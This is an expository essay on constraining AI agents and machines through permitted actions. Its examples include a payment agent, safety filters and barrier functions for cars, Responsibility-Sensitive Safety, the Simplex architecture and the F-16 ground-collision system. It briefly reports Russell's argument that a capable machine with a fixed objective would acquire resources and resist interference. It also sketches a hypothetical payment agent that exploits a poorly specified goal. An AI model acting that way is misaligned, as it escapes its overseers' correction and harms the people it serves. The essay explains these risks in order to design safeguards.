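# Specifying Permitted Actions for AI Agents: Alignment Treated as a Control Problem

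## Specifying permitted actions instead of values

An automated agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. People can direct an agent by stating or teaching what it should want and letting it find the means. Those wants can be expressed as a reward, a utility function (which scores how good each outcome is) or a set of preferences. Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, uses this approach, called value specification. Control engineers often specify instead what a machine may do, how far it may deviate and what happens when it reaches a limit, and say little about what it should value. Engineers now apply the same method to agents that learn and to agents built on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

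### One agent, specified twice

In *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*, Smith describes a pilot in which an agent run by the payments company BILL pays business customers' invoices without human authentication. According to The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments*, the controls tie each payment to a specific invoice and to an instruction the customer has approved.

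Suppose a firm gives an agent like this the goal of keeping the total cost of paying suppliers as low as possible, counting late fees as losses and early-payment discounts as gains. To pursue this goal well, the agent pays every supplier who offers a discount on the day the invoice arrives. This may empty the account the week before payday, because the goal does not include wages. The agent can also leave a small supplier who charges no late fee unpaid indefinitely, and it would count a 3% discount on a forged invoice as a gain. The firm can add terms for wages, small suppliers and fraud, but it must weight each new term against all the others, and it will tend to discover omissions through the agent's behaviour.

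Now the same firm writes a different specification. The agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, up to $10,000 per invoice and $40,000 a day, and may not make a payment that would take the balance below $20,000. In any other case it must stop and ask. Writing or checking these rules doesn't require anyone to work out what the firm values.

Specifying permitted actions still leaves much open. An agent that pays nobody complies perfectly, so the firm still has to give it a task, and that task may well be the old goal. A badly chosen goal now operates within limits, but those limits also allow whatever looks regular. An approved supplier can bill $9,000 for $900 worth of paper without breaking any of them. This kind of problem is fairly common. BILL says it flagged about $1.5 billion in customer payments in fiscal year 2026 as simple mistakes or unusual activity, such as a vendor's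 invoice for the wrong amount, according to The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams*.

Some firms require an agent to get approval at the last step. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, an agent from the software company Coupa prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production, but a person or a separate system had to approve their release before any money moved.

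The invoice agent is enough to fix the vocabulary. Its *state* consists of the facts that determine what can happen next: the balance, the unpaid invoices with their due dates, the sum already paid today. Its *actions* are to pay an invoice, to hold it or to ask. A *model* predicts how the state changes when the agent acts. Here a single line of arithmetic will do:

new balance = old balance − payment + receipts − direct debits

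A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the slightly more general definition common in machine learning, a function from states to probabilities over actions. The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, such as an overdrawn account.

An *admissible action* is one that the specification permits in the current state, so whether an action is admissible can change when the state does. With $27,000 in the account and $35,000 already paid today, the agent may pay an invoice for $5,000 but not one for $6,000, which would exceed the daily limit. Tomorrow morning it may pay either. A *tolerance* is a stated allowance. It can be a margin for error (such as the $20,000 reserve), a limit on a quantity, or an accepted probability of violation (such as one wrong payment in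 a thousand).

A state can be outside the failure set even though failure is already unavoidable. Suppose the balance is $25,000, no receipts are due, and the tax office will debit $30,000 tomorrow whatever the agent does. No limit has been broken yet, but the account will be overdrawn tomorrow. Engineers therefore work with the *safe set*, the states from which some way of acting avoids failure permanently. The firm in the example chose its reserve by intuition, but engineers have to compute the safe set from the model.

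### Costs and constraints

An agent weighs a cost against other things, whereas a constraint is a condition that an option must meet before any weighing starts. If the firm enters an overdraft in the agent's goal as a cost of $100, and a supplier offers $150 off for payment today, an agent working as specified will overdraw the account and come out $50 ahead. At a cost of $1,000, a discount of $1,200 has the same effect. If the firm makes avoiding an overdraft a constraint instead, the agent won't overdraw the account for a discount of any size.

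Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, set the two forms side by side. Let f(x) be the quantity to minimise, g(x) the quantity to limit and ε the permitted level:

constrained: minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε

penalised: minimise f(x) + c·g(x), for some fixed weight c

In the first form, solutions that break the limit are "inadmissible, regardless of their objective value". In convex problems, any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted and scores no worse than the mixture of their scores. For these problems, under mild conditions, some value of c makes the second form give the same answer as the first, although the designer rarely knows that value. For other problems, there may be no such value.

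Their counterexample is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below ε. The cosine falls and the sine rises as x grows, so the best choice is the largest x the limit allows. For ε = 0.5 that is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x, and no value of c leads to π/6, because the curve arches upward in the middle and its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the permitted level. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the sine is 0, well within the limit, but the cosine is 1, its highest value.

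They also object to c on more practical grounds. It has no meaning on its own, whereas the level ε is in units that anyone can check (dollars, or the share of unsafe answers). Searching for a value of c that gave 50% sparsity, meaning that half of a neural network's parameters are zero, took seven full training runs. Raising ε also visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering c can look like routine tuning.

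The distinction between a penalty and a constraint is less clear inside the algorithms. A common way to solve a constrained problem is to attach a weight λ to the constraint and adjust it during training, raising λ when the measured cost exceeds its limit and lowering it when there is slack. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. The designer sets the limit and the algorithm searches for the weight needed to meet it, whereas a designer who fixes the weight has to accept whatever level of cost results. The agent can still break the limit during this search. Using a very large fixed penalty instead is a poor substitute. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), notes that with smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, matching the constrained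 problem exactly typically requires the weight to go to infinity, and that large weights make training noisy and the resulting behaviour overcautious.

Not every wish should be a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues leave soft preferences to penalties, and they concede that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data. The firm's wish to pay small suppliers early is a preference that can reasonably give way to a large discount. Some requirements fall between preferences and strict constraints, and a tolerance can express them. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), designers of video-game characters state how often certain events should occur, and the learning algorithm finds the weights. The paper's experiments also showed that hand-tuned rewards scale poorly as the desired behaviour becomes more complex.

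### Open and closed loops

"Control" here means the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems, as in Åström and Murray's (2006) textbook on feedback. This differs from "AI control", a security research programme on getting useful work from AI models that may be untrustworthy.

In open-loop control, a controller carries out a plan without measuring the result. Suppose the firm has $60,000 in its account on the first of the month and schedules $75,000 in payments, expecting to receive $40,000 from a customer and end with $25,000. If the customer does not pay, an agent that follows the schedule overdraws the account by $15,000. In closed-loop control, or feedback, the controller measures the result and corrects its next action. An agent that reads the balance before each payment stops when it reaches the $20,000 reserve and asks, without needing to know why the money is missing.

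Engineers rely on feedback because their models are always somewhat wrong. *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms* (Antsaklis, 2011) uses the example of a car on a hill. To hold the car's speed without feedback (in open loop), the driver would need to know in advance exactly where the slope begins, how the engine responds to more fuel and whether a headwind is coming. With a speedometer, the driver can press the pedal when the car slows. Åström and Murray plot the response of a simple cruise control for cars of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 kg. All three cars approach the desired speed within about five seconds, although the controller responds only to the error in speed and its accumulated sum.

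How badly open-loop control can fail is visible in one equation from Antsaklis. Take a system with output y and input u that obeys a·(dy/dt) + y = u, and a controller that cancels the system's own behaviour and replaces it with a smooth approach to the target over a time set by c. The controller needs the value of a. If the engineer knows it exactly, the output follows 1 − e^(−t/c) and settles at the target of 1. If the estimate is off by a small amount δ, the output also contains the term

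(δ / (a − c)) · e^(−t/a)

This term dies away if a is positive, but if a is negative it grows without bound, however small δ is. The system is then unstable and diverges when left alone, like a broom balanced on a hand. Antsaklis concludes that stabilising an unstable system in open loop is realistically impossible.

Feedback has its own drawbacks. A badly designed loop can make a stable system oscillate or run away, and sensor noise affects the actions. Feedback also corrects an error only after it has occurred, which is a problem when the error can't be undone, as with a payment to a fraudster. Limits on action therefore combine measurement with prediction. The controller reads the current state, uses the model to predict where the proposed action leads, and blocks the action if the prediction crosses a limit. Each new measurement removes accumulated error, so the model can be rough as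 long as its error between readings stays within the tolerance.

### Wiener, Russell and Arkin

People have worried about giving machines badly chosen goals since at least 1960. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

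Wiener's warning was about machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to interfere once they are running. The exact purpose matters less where people can interfere in time. He was not optimistic that they could, because human action is itself "a feedback action" and depends on information arriving soon enough. The factory owner could have stopped production on any day but did not know that he needed to. A limit that a program checks before every action partly addresses this problem. Requiring the agent to ask a person helps only if the agent waits for the answer and the person knows the relevant facts.

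In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticises his field's "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine optimises it. He thinks this is unworkable outside the laboratory because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a fixed objective is likely to acquire resources and resist interference. He extends the criticism to control theory because control theorists minimise cost functions. This is fair for a controller that only minimises a cost function, but less fair for one that can act only within set limits. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. His approach still relies on values rather than limits on actions, and whether such limits could replace values is disputed.

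In 2009, Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an "ethical governor" for armed robots, an early attempt to build such limits into a robot. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within its speed range. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It encodes prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and obligations from the rules of engagement alone. A lethal action goes ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The governor then searches for the weapon and release point that do the least collateral damage, and blocks the action if the damage is still too high for the importance of the target. If the governor blocks an action, the robot resumes its mission and the planning software receives the rule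 that blocked it.

In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the zone where it was permitted to attack. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another mission, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but risked a death in the taxi, which the table of permitted damage allowed. Arkin intended the design to be used beyond weapons, and told Robohub that his group had developed a version for health care.

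The guarantees a system of this kind can give, whether it governs a drone, a car or a payment agent, depend on who defines the permitted set, what model the set relies on, what the system does when an action falls outside it, and what has been measured. International law and military commanders define the governor's permitted set. The governor needs a perception system that can tell combatants from civilians, which Arkin's team assumed, and estimates of blast damage, which they made up for the demonstration. If firing is outside the permitted set, the robot does not fire. That fallback suits a weapon but would be useless to an aircraft in a dive. In simulated missions the rules worked as written, but the missions did not measure how often a real drone would mistake a hospital for a barracks.

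## Cars: computing a safe distance

The failure set for a car is easy to define. It contains every state in which the distance to whatever is ahead has fallen to zero. But a car can be outside this set and still be certain to crash. Suppose a car is approaching a stalled lorry at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and can brake at up to 6 m/s². A car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, where v is its speed and b its strongest braking, so this one needs 900/12 = 75 m. At 60 m from the lorry, a rule that checks only the next tenth of a second would let the driver continue without braking, even though the crash is already certain. Full braking from that point can only reduce the impact speed to about 13 m/s.

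A useful permitted set has to exclude such states, so engineers look for a property called *forward invariance*. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. For a machine with controls, this means that some policy can keep it inside. A safe set has this property and contains no failure states. To show that the machine never leaves the set, engineers only need to show that every step that starts inside it also ends inside it, rather than check infinitely many future moments one by one.

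Some safe sets are too small to be useful. For example, a car parked in an empty garage stays in a safe set as long as it never moves. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) recall prototype driverless cars that took the off-ramp because they couldn't find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway. Engineers therefore want the largest safe set. For the car and the lorry, this set contains every combination of distance d and speed v where d is at least v²/(2b).

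Few machines have such a short formula. The general method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from failure and gives each state a value. The value is the smallest margin (here, the distance to the lorry) that will occur from that state onwards, given the best control and the worst disturbances. States with a value of zero or more make up the largest safe set. For the car, the best control is full braking and the value is d − v²/(2b). In most other cases, a computer has to calculate the values on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a grid for two variables, such as distance and speed, has 10,000 points, and a grid for six has a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. For larger systems, engineers approximate the values or accept a smaller safe set that they can compute.

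### From the safe set to a limit on acceleration

Knowing the safe set doesn't yet tell a program which commands to block. A *control barrier function* converts the set into a limit on the next command. Wieland and Allgöwer proposed the idea in 2007, and Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, refined it. The function, h, is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car it is

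h = d − v²/(2b)

which is the number of metres that would be left over after an emergency stop.

The next step is to find how fast h changes. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed v changes at the rate u, the car's acceleration (negative when it brakes). This gives

dh/dt = −v − v·u/b

At constant speed (u = 0), h falls by 30 m every second. Under full braking (u = −b), h does not change, because the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate as the distance to the lorry.

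The barrier condition is that h may fall no faster than αh, where α is a constant that the designer chooses:

−v − v·u/b ≥ −αh

Solving for u gives the limit on acceleration:

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

With b = 6 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, a car at 30 m/s has these limits:

| Distance to the lorry | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 75 m | 1.5 m/s² |
| 135 m | 60 m | 0 (hold speed) |
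| 100 m | 25 m | −3.5 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

The condition keeps the car in the safe set because the rate at which h may fall shrinks as h does. If h starts at 75 m, it is at least 75·e^(−0.5t) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero. The car can also always stay within the limit, because αh/v is never negative inside the safe set and so the limit never requires more braking than b.

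Ames and colleagues criticise older versions of the condition for not letting h fall at all. For this car, that would mean α = 0 and a limit of u ≤ −b, which is full braking at any distance from the lorry. A larger α allows later braking. With α = 0.5, the driver can hold 30 m/s until 135 m from the lorry. If the driver keeps requesting that speed, the required braking then builds up gradually and peaks at about 4.9 m/s². With α = 2, the driver can hold 30 m/s until 90 m but then has to brake much more abruptly.

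The derivation treats time as continuous, but a computer checks the limit at intervals. In Hsu and colleagues' proof for this case, α must be less than one divided by the interval, so a program that checks every tenth of a second needs an α below 10. Designers usually also add a small margin, because distance and speed keep changing between checks.

### The smallest change to the driver's command

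A safety filter uses this limit to correct commands while the car is moving. At each moment it takes the command u₀ from the driver (or from an automatic driving program) and solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − u₀)², subject to u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 100 m from the lorry, the acceleration limit is −3.5 m/s². If the driver asks to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead. It changes nothing if the driver is already braking at 4 m/s². With a single command, the filter applies the requested acceleration or the limit, whichever is lower. With several controls and several limits, the problem becomes a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that a computer can solve hundreds of times a second.

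Ames and colleagues worked this out for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and slows down behind slower traffic. In their simulation, a 1,650 kg car with a set speed of 22 m/s comes up behind a slower car that starts 150 m ahead. The car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind, which is about 40 m at its set speed. The gap is a constraint and the set speed is only a preference, so the car drives below its set speed whenever the two conflict.

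Their first controller had no limit on wheel force. It kept the 1.8-second gap but exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. The team then capped both at a quarter of gravity, about 2.5 m/s², and had to design two new barrier functions, because a car that may brake only gently has to start braking earlier. The "optimal" one accounts for the required gap shrinking as the car slows down. They call it optimal because, for a model without drag, it gives the largest safe set that the brakes allow. The "conservative" one has a simpler formula and requires the full initial gap throughout. In simulation, the car met every constraint with both functions and followed more closely with the optimal one. An earlier conference paper from the same research ran the controllers in real time on scale-model cars.

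In the lane-keeping problem, a car may drift up to 0.9 m from the centre of its lane and accelerate sideways at up to 0.3 g. The barrier function is the sideways distance left minus the distance the car needs to stop drifting, which is the square of its sideways speed divided by twice the maximum sideways acceleration. This is the stalled-lorry formula applied to sideways motion. A car drifting at 1 m/s needs about 17 cm to stop drifting, so the filter has to act before the distance left falls to 17 cm.

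People derived both formulas by hand by working out how the car stops. Ames and colleagues left open how to find barrier functions for machines in general when the controls have limits, and seven years later Hsu and colleagues still called finding valid barrier functions an open challenge. The tutorial *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) describes a partial solution, which is to find a barrier function for a much simpler model of the machine and extend it to the full model. Other researchers learn barrier functions from data, with somewhat less certainty.

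Hsu and colleagues describe every safety filter as a combination of a monitor that checks each proposed action, a rule for changing the action, and a fallback policy, which for the car is full braking. They prove that a filter keeps a machine safe if it only allows actions after which the fallback would still work. The car therefore only has to remain able to make an emergency stop, even if it never makes one.

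The filter does not depend on where the driver is going or why, so the same one works for a commuter, a taxi or a learning program that still makes bad decisions. Engineers can also improve the driving program without redesigning the filter. For the same reason, *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends that language models in physical systems set only goals and limits, while a fast, certified controller does the steering.

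The filter above begins to act well before the edge of the safe set. A maximally permissive filter would impose the fallback only when the next command would take the car out of the set. If the driver keeps pushing towards the edge, control can then switch rapidly between driver and filter. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared a filter of this type with a smoother one for drivers in motorsport. The smoother filter made driving significantly safer than it was without assistance, and it preserved more of the drivers' agency than the maximally permissive filter. According to Princeton University's account of the study, drivers were also more satisfied with it. So forbidding as little as possible is not always the best way to leave people in control, at least if the filter then has to override them suddenly.

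### When the brakes are weaker than the model

The filter's guarantee depends on b. Suppose the road is damp and the car can only brake at 5 m/s². It now needs 900/10 = 90 m to stop from 30 m/s, but the filter still works with b = 6. A van ahead changes lanes and reveals the stalled lorry 80 m away. The filter calculates that h is 5 m, so the car counts as safe, and it orders braking at 5.5 m/s², which the car can't deliver. Braking as hard as it can, the car hits the lorry at

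√(900 − 2 · 5 · 80) = 10 m/s

If the lorry had been visible from farther away, the car would have stopped in time, because the gradual braking peaks at 4.9 m/s², which the weaker brakes can just deliver. This is luck, since nobody chose α with damp roads in mind.

The usual remedy is a *robust margin*. Engineers state a range for each uncertain quantity and require the car to be safe for every value in that range. If they know only that b lies between 5 and 7, they use 5, and the driver must stay 15 m farther back at 30 m/s. A half-second delay in the brakes adds another 15 m, and a distance sensor that can be wrong by 2 m adds 2 more, so the required distance is 107 m instead of 75 m.

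The shorter the visibility, the slower a robot or car has to move to be able to stop in time. For a robot in a building it hasn't mapped, Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that rejects any action after which the robot could not stop within the space it has already seen. For a car in fog that can see 75 m ahead, the highest safe speed is √(2 · b · 75), where b is the braking deceleration the engineers can count on. That is 30 m/s if b is 6 m/s², about 27 m/s for 5 and about 24 m/s for 4. A car designed for the worst case will drive slower than it needs to on a dry day with good brakes.

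With enough margins, a machine may stop doing anything. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem, and it is worst around people, because the worst a nearby person could do is usually very bad. Adjusting the barrier function during operation can recover some performance. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) demonstrates this for adaptive cruise control and finds that it makes the method less conservative.

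Engineers can also accept a small probability of failure instead of guarding against every case. Hsu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump does little harm. They are warier about cars, because many dangerous traffic events are each so rare that a statistical assessment can miss them. A car could fail every time in some unusual situation and still perform well on average.

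They also argue that a safety guarantee states the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen, and so reject the complaint that such guarantees promise the impossible. Car engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*, which can include the weather, the road type and other drivers' behaviour. For the car with b = 5, the domain is any road on which it can brake at 5 m/s² or more.

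### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car can measure its own brakes but not what the driver in front is about to do. In the middle lane of a busy highway, with other cars on all sides, it cannot rule out a collision, because any of them could swerve into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) start from this situation in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* and conclude that a car that had to avoid it would never leave the parking lot. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and named their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS.

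RSS changes the failure set so that the car may be involved in an accident but must never cause one. It bases its definition of "cause" on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and converts that duty into formulas. The RSS paper argues that human drivers already make reasonable assumptions about each other, because nobody could drive otherwise.

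They wanted formulas because demonstrating safety by driving would be impractical. Human driving in the United States causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they think society will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Showing this by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and every change to the software would restart the count. Even that might not be enough, because they show that a system that causes one fatal accident per billion hours would have at least a 13% chance of driving a billion hours without any.

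The central formula gives the minimum distance between a car and the one in front when both travel in the same direction:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The terms follow the order of events in the worst case that the model considers. The front car suddenly brakes. The rear car, travelling at v_r, covers v_r·ρ metres during its response time ρ. It may also be speeding up at a rate of up to a, which adds up to ½·a·ρ² metres. It then brakes from this higher speed at a rate of at least b_min, which takes at most the distance in the third term. The front car, which started at speed v_f, brakes at b_max at most, so it covers at least the distance in the last term before it stops, and the rear car can use that distance too. If the response time is zero and the front car is standing still, only v²/(2b)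 is left, as for the lorry.

Take two cars at 30 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and front-car braking of up to 8 m/s². If the rear car can count on braking at 4 m/s², the distance is

30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 m

If the rear car can always brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term drops to about 85 m and the distance to about 60 m. At this speed, a lane of cars 5 m long carries about 1,000 cars an hour at the longer distance and about 1,660 at the shorter one. But if a car follows at 60 m and can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the front car at more than 18 m/s.

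When the distance falls below the minimum, RSS requires a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, until the distance is safe again, it must brake at b_min or harder and, if it stops, stay stopped. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car starts from the fact that an accident can happen only after the distance has become unsafe. At the moment it becomes unsafe, exactly enough room is left for the proper response. So the rear car either stops in time or gets back to a safe distance, and the same argument then applies again.

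A car usually has more than one neighbour. RSS calculates a limit on acceleration for each one, and the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this work. An added rule that a car must speed up when another approaches fast from behind could require it to accelerate and brake at the same time. When two cars meet head-on, both have to stop, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. With the same response time and acceleration, two cars approaching each other at 30 m/s need about 275 m between them if the one in the wrong lane brakes at 6 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s².

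### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can supply the values of a, ρ, b_min and b_max. If engineers set b_max very high, the assumptions will almost never fail, but the car will drive extremely defensively. In the limit, it treats every moving car ahead as if it were standing still, and the safe distance in the example above grows from 60 m to 116 m. The researchers want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ between human and robot drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

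IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has taken on part of this work with its standard 2846, published in 2022. The standard lists the minimum assumptions that developers of automated driving systems have to consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. In IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), the working group illustrates the problem by asking whether a car should allow for someone jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or only for what experience makes foreseeable.

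Developers still have to find numbers for these assumptions. IEEE's recommended practice 3321 (IEEE, 2024) offers methods for choosing values, updating them as a traffic situation develops and checking them against what the safety model does. On its working-group page, IEEE warns that following this practice does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. An amendment to the standard, 2846a, followed in 2025 and is intended to cover more scenarios and more types of road user (IEEE, 2024). IEEE lists no further projects by the group.

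The companies that build these systems have had a large part in this. Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye, chaired the working group for more than two years. IEEE (2022) reported that by June 2022 Francesca Favaro of the driverless-car company Waymo was acting chair and Kevin Gay of Uber was secretary. These people know the subject, but their employers have an interest in assumptions that let cars drive quickly.

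The evidence for RSS is strongest on the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the same-lane rules in a formal language and uses a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that they rule out collisions. It then translates the model into code and runs it in simulation, with monitors that report any disagreement between the simulated cars and the model. These checks make an error in the formula or in its translation into software much less likely, but they can't show how often real drivers brake harder than 8 m/s².

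Engineers need recordings of traffic for that. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the method in IEEE 2846 to driving scenarios and expressed the behaviour of other road users as bounds on their motion. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, cites a calibration of RSS on recordings of everyday driving and an implementation for a set of typical pre-crash situations from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Studies like these can show whether the assumed values fit the way people drive, but only crash records from the road could show whether cars that follow RSS crash less often.

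The main criticism of RSS concerns the word "reasonable". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive driving, which RSS permits, and aggressive driving, which it forbids, depends on what a particular society accepts. RSS guarantees zero accidents only if all cars follow its rules, and real roads also have drunk drivers, falling cargo and children chasing balls. Any choice of numbers therefore divides the remaining risk between the people in the car and everyone around it, so the choice is partly ethical.

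Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would reply that human drivers make the same kind of assumptions without stating them, and that people can at least inspect and correct a written number. This is an advantage, but the number could still be wrong. A car could also adjust its assumptions to the behaviour it observes, for example by keeping a greater distance from an erratic driver. Hsu and colleagues caution that such methods usually lose the guarantee of permanent safety unless they add further assumptions about people. They expect deciding which assumptions are acceptable to become a priority for engineers and regulators.

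If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 45 m instead of 56, and a car following at the approved 60 m can hit it at up to 12 m/s. Under the definitions in RSS, the rear car responded properly and is not responsible for the collision.

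## Aircraft: an automatic recovery manoeuvre as the fallback

A car's filter can fall back on full braking because a stopped car is usually out of danger. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that ends in safe flight, and it has to begin while there is still room to complete it.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the *Simplex architecture*, a design for systems with a controller too complex to verify. The design adds a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that hands control to it while it can still recover the system. The system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one (Crenshaw, 2008).

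In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved the slow one correct but cannot verify the fast one. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but may not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a checker runs through the list once to confirm that the order is right. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, and would be even if a person sorted the list by hand in place of the fast program.

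Flight commands are harder to check than lists, because often nobody can say whether a command is correct. It is easier to check whether the simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable after the command, so Sha's switch checks that instead. If the simple controller could not, the switch rejects the command. Otherwise it lets the command through, even if the command is wrong. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions that the secondary one could also handle.

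The safety proof works one step at a time. Suppose the simple controller can recover the aircraft from its present state. The complex controller proposes a command, and the switch predicts the state that would follow. If the simple controller could recover from that state too, the switch allows the command, and the same assumption holds at the next step. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately, while it can still recover the aircraft. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller chose its command, so that controller can be a neural network, a program full of errors or an unconscious pilot. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller, the prediction and the switch.

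Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch, and that the simple part always runs on time. If a faulty navigation program can overwrite the memory where the switch stores its limits, the proof no longer applies.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses *run-time assurance* as a general name for safety filters, including both Simplex and the barrier-function filters used for cars. If a machine has too many state variables for engineers to compute its safe set in advance, the filter can instead simulate the fallback policy from the current state and check whether it avoids the failure set. The simulated path has to end somewhere the machine can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. A simulation of limited length can then show permanent safety,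 provided the model is right.

Prediction errors in the simulation grow with the length of the path. The filter also treats a state as unsafe if this particular fallback fails from it, even if a better manoeuvre would save the aircraft.

### Predicting the recovery of an F-16

The US Air Force has had a switch of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since 2014. It is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

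Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, nine times the force of gravity, and the turn became a dive. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

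*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes how the program repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began at that moment. The recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. A second part of the program takes the aircraft's position from its navigation system and scans a stored map of the terrain ahead. The scanned area is usually fan-shaped and bends into the turn when the aircraft is turning. In a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The program divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a side profile of the terrain. If the predicted recovery path touches this profile, the program starts the recovery, or "fly-up".

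A rough calculation shows how much height this takes. Suppose the aircraft flies at a constant speed v, needs one second to roll level, and then follows a circular arc. Of the 5 g, about 1 g only offsets the aircraft's weight, so about 4 g is left to bend the path upwards. In a dive at angle γ, the height lost is

v·sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ)/(4g)

The first term is the loss during the roll and the second is the loss during the pull-up. At 250 m/s (about 490 knots) this gives:

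| Dive angle | Height needed to recover | Height 1.5 seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 120 m | 220 m |
| 30° | 340 m | 530 m |
| 60° | 1,010 m | 1,340 m |

An ideal system would start the recovery between the two heights. Below the first it is too late to recover, and above the second pilots consider a fly-up premature.

Once Auto GCAS begins a fly-up, it continues the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. This avoids rapid switching between automatic and pilot control.

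### Why preventing collisions comes last

Auto GCAS has three top-level requirements, which Griffin and colleagues list in order of precedence as "Do No Harm", "Do Not Interfere" and "Prevent Collisions". The system therefore stays inactive if preventing a collision might endanger the aircraft or keep the pilot from carrying out the mission.

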